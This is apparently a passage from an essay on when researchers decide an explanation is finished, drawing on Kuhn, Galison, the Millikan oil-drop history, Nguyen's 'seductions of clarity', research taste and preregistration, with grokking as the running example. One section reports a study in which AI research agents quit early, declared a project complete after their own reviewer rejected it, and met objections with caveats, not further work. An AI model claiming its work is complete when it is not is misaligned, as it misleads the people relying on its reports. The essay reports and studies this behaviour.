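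Suppose the team can first run a test that a right explanation passes 90% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. If the team goes ahead only after a pass, the expected gain is 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.4 weeks. That is 2.4 weeks more than going ahead without the test, so the team should run the test if it takes one week, but not if it takes three months.

| Situation | Value of the test |
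|---|---|
| 80% confident, mistake costs 20 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
| The same team after one pass, considering a second such test | 0 |
| After one pass, but a mistake costs 200 weeks | 6.4 weeks |
| 95% confident from the start, mistake costs 20 weeks | 0 |

If the model passes a first test, the team's confidence rises to about 95%. If it then fails a second, confidence falls to about 69%, but going ahead is still slightly better than giving up. Neither result would change what the team does, so the second test has no value, however little effort it takes. If a mistake would set the team back 200 weeks, the team should go ahead only after two passes, so the second test is valuable.

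The last row shows the danger of overconfidence. An overconfident team would calculate that its first test is worthless, so it would never find out that it was overconfident. The calculation also counts only the team's own gains. An experiment that isn't worth a week of the team's time may be worth far more than that to other people who rely on the explanation.

### Reasonable agreement

Even a team with unlimited time has to decide when a result is close enough to the prediction. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, discussed this in "The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science" (1961). Textbooks often print a theory's predictions beside measured values, and Kuhn asked what these tables are for. Bloor (2016), in *The Pendulum as a Social Institution*, reproduces his example, to which the last column here adds the size of the gap:

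| Theory | Experiment | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.414 | 1.418 | 0.28% |
| 1.732 | 1.725 | 0.40% |
| 2.236 | 2.237 | 0.04% |

To judge from the table whether the theory agrees with the facts, a reader needs to know how close is close enough, because the numbers never match exactly. Kuhn thought that readers learn this from the table itself. A student who finds 1.725 next to 1.732 in a respected textbook learns that a gap of 0.4% is acceptable in this subject. Kuhn admitted that this is circular, and wrote that the only possible criterion of agreement is that the numbers appear with their theory "in a professionally accepted text". In Bloor's comparison, a profession makes an agreement reasonable by treating it as reasonable, just as people make a metal disc a coin by treating it as one.

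The standard for agreement between theory and measurement varies widely between subjects. Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, cite two of Kuhn's examples. In spectroscopy, reasonable agreement meant that the first six or eight digits matched. In the theory of stellar brightness, physicists often accepted agreement within a factor of ten. The standard also tightens as people learn where the errors come from. A real pendulum's string has weight, its bob has size, and it swings through air, so someone who ignores all three can expect only rough agreement with Newton's theory.

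Papers on grokking now set this kind of example. Truong, Truong and colleagues' formula for the delay has an average error of about 18%, so a later formula with an error of 40% will probably look poor by comparison. Kuhn's circularity is only partial here, because the variation between seeds sets a lower limit on the error that doesn't depend on any textbook. How much error above that limit is acceptable depends on the theory's purpose or, failing that, on the habits of the field.

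### How experiments end

Galison's *How Experiments End* (1987) examines how experimenters decide that an effect is real. Mayo (1994) quotes his view that their real concern is with local ways to remove or measure the background, rather than with changes of world view. Background events look like the signal but have another cause.

His longest case is the search for neutral currents in the early 1970s. A neutrino that hits an atomic nucleus usually turns into a muon. Some new theories implied that it could also bounce off and remain a neutrino, producing no muon. Two groups looked for such collisions, one in Europe with the Gargamelle detector and one near Chicago. Stray neutrons could cause events that looked the same, so removing this background was central to the experiment, as Franklin (1988) notes in a review of the book.

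The Chicago group first saw events without muons, then rebuilt its detector and saw hardly any. It drafted a paper reporting that neutral currents were absent. But other particles were getting through a steel shield, and the detector was counting them as muons, which hid the events without muons. David Cline, a physicist in the group, had long believed that neutral currents did not exist, but he finally told his colleagues that he did not see how to make the effects go away.

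Cline gave up his position after repeated attempts to remove the effect failed, which is a better reason to stop than agreement with an expected answer. In a contrasting case from the book, Einstein and Wander de Haas expected a value of 1 for a magnetic property of the electron, and in 1915 they reported a measurement within about 10% of it. Later experiments gave about 2.

Franklin takes Galison to mean that experimenters' theories and instruments help determine which alternatives they consider, not that theory dictates results. Researchers can't rule out an alternative that hasn't occurred to them. None of the rival explanations that Shah compared with circuit efficiency in 2023 involved rounding errors, which Prieto and colleagues later showed could prevent grokking altogether.

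### The electron's charge

According to a well-known story, physicists once stopped checking their measurements too early because of an earlier result. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) quotes Richard Feynman's version. Robert Millikan measured the charge on an electron with falling oil drops and got a slightly wrong answer because he used the wrong value for the viscosity of air. Each later published value was a little higher than the last, until they settled at the right number. According to Feynman, physicists who got a number far above Millikan's looked for a mistake and usually found one, while those who got a number close to his did not look as hard.

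Millikan's 1913 measurement of the electron's charge had an error bar of 0.2%, according to the American Physical Society. The American Institute of Physics puts the actual error at 0.5% and attributes most of it to the viscosity of air.

The steady climb Feynman described is harder to find. In the units of the time, Millikan's value was 4.774. The physicist Raymond Birge, who regularly reviewed the evidence on physical constants, recommended 4.770 in 1929 and 4.8025 in 1941, close to the modern 4.8032. In between, physicists had obtained higher values from X-rays, a method that does not involve air, and had corrected the figure for the viscosity of air. This looks more like a switch between two levels than a slow climb. Oil-drop experiments that used Millikan's viscosity figure would have stayed close to his value even if the experimenters were unbiased. Some of them may have behaved as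 Feynman said, but he gave no laboratory records to show it.

The speed of light is a better example. Bokulich and Bocchi list the values that Birge compared in 1929, in kilometres per second. One experiment gave 299,796 ± 4 and another 299,700 ± 30, so at least one error bar was far too small. A third had given 299,710 ± 30, but Birge reprocessed its data and got 299,790 ± 10. The value is now 299,792.458 by definition, so the reprocessing moved the third result towards both the most precise measurement and the true value. But twelve years later Birge recommended 299,776 ± 4, which is wrong by four times its stated error. In 1957 he explained such cases by saying that an experimenter whose result is far from the accepted value keeps searching for errors until the result comes close to it, and then stops, perhaps leaving in place an error that earlier experiments shared.

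Researchers who train networks look for a bug when a run contradicts the theory they are testing, but they usually put a run that confirms it straight into the paper.

### The feeling of clarity

The decision to stop can also come from a feeling. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity* (2021), argues that feeling clear about something tends to end inquiry into it. The argument has four premises:

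1. People have too little time and attention to investigate most questions fully.
2. They therefore need a quick signal that they have thought enough about a question for now.
3. The feeling of clarity is one of the signals they commonly use.
4. This feeling can occur without understanding.

People will therefore sometimes stop before they find the flaws in an explanation. Someone who can produce the feeling of clarity artificially can also make people stop. This is Nguyen's main concern, and his examples are conspiracy theories and the numerical scores that bureaucracies use.

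Premise 3 needs the most support. Nguyen cites experiments on fluency, the ease with which people process information. Participants were more likely to believe statements that were familiar or in a more legible font. These experiments concern accepting a statement, which is not quite the same as ending an investigation. Nguyen presents the premise as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. Nie (2024), in *The dark side of clarity*, goes further and argues that clear experiences can sometimes compel belief.

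A feeling of clarity can be reasonable evidence that an explanation is right. Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, whom Nguyen cites, calculated that fluency is a good guide to truth when most of the statements a person encounters are true. The same reasoning applies to explanations. Suppose that 80% of right explanations and 40% of wrong ones feel clear. An explanation that feels clear is then right 67% of the time if half of all proposed explanations are right, but only 18% of the time if one in ten is. New explanations of puzzling phenomena are probably closer to the second case.

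The philosopher J. D. Trout objects that science doesn't need the feeling of understanding, because scientists can recognise a good explanation by its predictions and tests. Nguyen accepts that this may be the right ideal for a community that works on a question for generations. But a researcher must still decide whether to run another test, and Trout's advice helps only if someone runs the test. Researchers who study small networks have an advantage here, since a test can show within a day that an idea about grokking is wrong.

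In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured the gap between how well people feel they understand something and how well they do. In the first of twelve studies, 16 Yale graduate students rated their understanding of 48 things, mostly devices, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how a few of them worked, such as a zipper, a cylinder lock or a helicopter, and rated themselves again. They gave another rating after answering a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and finally compared their knowledge with an expert's description. Their ratings of their original understanding fell once they had tried to explain. Further studies found the same in other groups. The drop was much smaller for facts such as countries' capitals, and largely absent for film plots and for procedures such as cooking a dish.

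Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They suggested that people mistake what they can see, or could work out with the device in front of them, for what they know. The participants were not experts on zippers, so the result does not automatically apply to researchers. But expertise may not prevent the illusion, since Matthew Fisher and Keil later found that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subjects.

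The explanation based on two competing circuits is easy to picture, so people may think they understand it better than they do. They can test this by trying to write down, without looking anything up, why a network trained on a middling amount of data should end with one circuit and not a mixture. Many would find that they didn't know about the condition on κ.

### Research taste

Experienced researchers often attribute such decisions to taste. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told newcomers in 2020 that they would develop taste in problems by watching which ideas prosper and which ones people forget. In 2025 posts on his research process, Neel Nanda, the head of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used the word more broadly, for the intuitions and judgement that guide open-ended decisions throughout a project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor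 and colleagues (2026) describe similar abilities as part of research that no automatic score can capture, including choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising that an approach has failed. On these accounts, research taste is a trained judgement of which questions and explanations are worth pursuing and when one is finished.

The argument for trusting taste is that it condenses experience. Nanda likens acquiring taste to training a network, which learns from many examples without anyone writing down the rule. A researcher who has seen many neat explanations fail may distrust a new one before being able to say what is wrong with it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust when the environment is regular and the person gets enough feedback to learn from. Debugging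 a small training run meets both conditions, since the answer arrives in minutes. Judging whether a phenomenon is understood meets them poorly, because it may take years to learn whether the judgment was right. Taste should therefore be more reliable for choosing the next run than for deciding when to stop.

One objection is that the feedback is often other people's opinions. Kirgis and colleagues summarise two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and roughly half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Someone who learns from such verdicts learns slowly, and partly learns what reviewers like. A common exercise, in which beginners rate research ideas and compare their ratings with a mentor's, has the same weakness because it measures agreement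 with the mentor, who may be wrong.

Few studies have tested researchers' taste directly, and the results are unflattering. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts pairs of research ideas and asked which had performed better on benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance, while a specially trained AI system was right 64.4% of the time. Comparing two methods is a different skill from judging an explanation, so this is only indirect evidence about how researchers decide to stop.

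Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their coauthors to predict how AI agents would do at research. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts. But nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix.

Researchers can reasonably use taste to decide where to look first, but their taste is weak evidence that an explanation is complete unless they have a record of written forecasts that others can check.

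### Whether AI agents know when they are finished

Agents in the experiment also had to decide when to stop. Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when data has changed. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for its own computation, and graphics processors for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original submissions then graded the results, acting as conference reviewers.

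The agents did all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked the judgement to identify when a problem was adequately solved. The logs show them stopping too early in several ways:

- The personas agent planned about 42 hours of open exploration and settled on a method after 5.
- The other agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours still available. It then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist.
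- Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Each agent could send drafts to a second agent that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, then stopped despite these signs that the work was unfinished. The reviewer was also too lenient, mostly giving "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. It is unclear whether it could recognise good work, because it never saw any.

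Kirgis and colleagues repeated one task with another system, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a set-up that made the agent resume whenever it stopped early. The agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It misjudged its budget in the opposite direction from the first agent, and its experiments were again too small to support its conclusions.

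Two research questions and a handful of runs are weak evidence. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not simply report failure. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They plan to repeat the work with newer systems. Still, the early stopping is consistent with other reports. For example, the operators of a leaderboard for agents that train small language models report that they had to prompt one system to continue each time it stopped before its time was up.

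### Registering predictions

Researchers can guard against stopping at a convenient moment by writing down their predictions and stopping rule before they see the results. Suppose two weight-decay settings cause exactly the same grokking delay. If an experimenter compares them after each equal batch of seeds, at the usual 5% significance level, and stops as soon as the difference is significant, the overall chance of a false positive is higher than 5%.

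| Maximum number of comparisons | Chance of a false "effect" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

Fixing the number of seeds in advance keeps the chance of a false positive at 5%. So does using a stricter threshold for each comparison, about 1.6% if there are five.

Some statisticians hold that the stopping rule doesn't matter, because evidence depends only on how probable the data are under each hypothesis. In their view, the seeds would have given the same delays whatever the experimenter had planned. Mayo's requirement of a severe test implies that the stopping rule does matter, because a method that "finds" an effect 19% of the time when there is none has not tested the claim severely. Mayo's position is safer for readers who can't see how many comparisons a team made.

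Registration appears to change what gets published. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which journals accept before anyone has the results. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Some of the difference may be because researchers register riskier hypotheses.

Registration has two weaknesses in the study of training. A small run takes so little compute that a team can try it privately before registering the "prediction". Much of the work also has no prediction to register. Timothy Nguyen (2026) observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers mostly explore from a reproducible baseline and seldom set out to confirm a prediction. Registration suits the last stage of such work, when a team has a model and wants to know whether it holds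 for a new architecture or task.

### Error limits and rival teams

Serlin and Lapsley's rule that researchers state the acceptable error beforehand deals with Kuhn's problem directly. A team that writes "we will count the formula as adequate if its average error on new settings is below 25%" can't later claim that 40% was reasonable. But the limit only works if someone enforces it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had an explicit standard, a paper good enough for NeurIPS, but they stopped even though their own reviewer judged that their work fell short of it.

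Having to answer to others may help researchers avoid stopping too early. Scientific American describes experiments in which psychologists lowered people's need for closure by telling them beforehand that they would have to defend their judgements. Physicists use blind analysis, in which they hide the final number from themselves until they have finished correcting for errors, so that they can't stop correcting when the number looks right. Similarly, an experimenter studying grokking could have a colleague relabel the runs, then decide which to exclude without knowing which had the stronger weight decay.

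Rival teams have probably helped the most so far. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling exponent stood until other groups with different habits tried to reproduce it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the networks in which Zhong and colleagues had found two algorithms, and argued that there was only one. A rival team has no reason to stop where the first team did, and may have a reason to continue. Kirgis and colleagues also recommend diversity within a team, and report that they disagreed among themselves about whether the agents' failures showed poor creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of an idea.

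Rival teams help less when they share an assumption. The oil-drop experimenters all used the same figure for the viscosity of air, and X-ray measurements of the electron's charge were valuable because they did not depend on that figure. For grokking, a second team that trains the same small transformers with the same optimiser is less useful than one that changes the arithmetic precision or removes weight decay.

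Rival researchers also need someone to pay them and publish their work. In *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, the theorist Matus Telgarsky suggests that conferences should protect less popular topics and slower timelines, and that senior researchers should make the requirements for hiring and promotion explicit. He also asks theorists to consider whether a question calls for a proof or a $1,000 experiment. For many open questions about grokking, the experiment would cost much less than that, but there is no researcher whose career would benefit from the answer.
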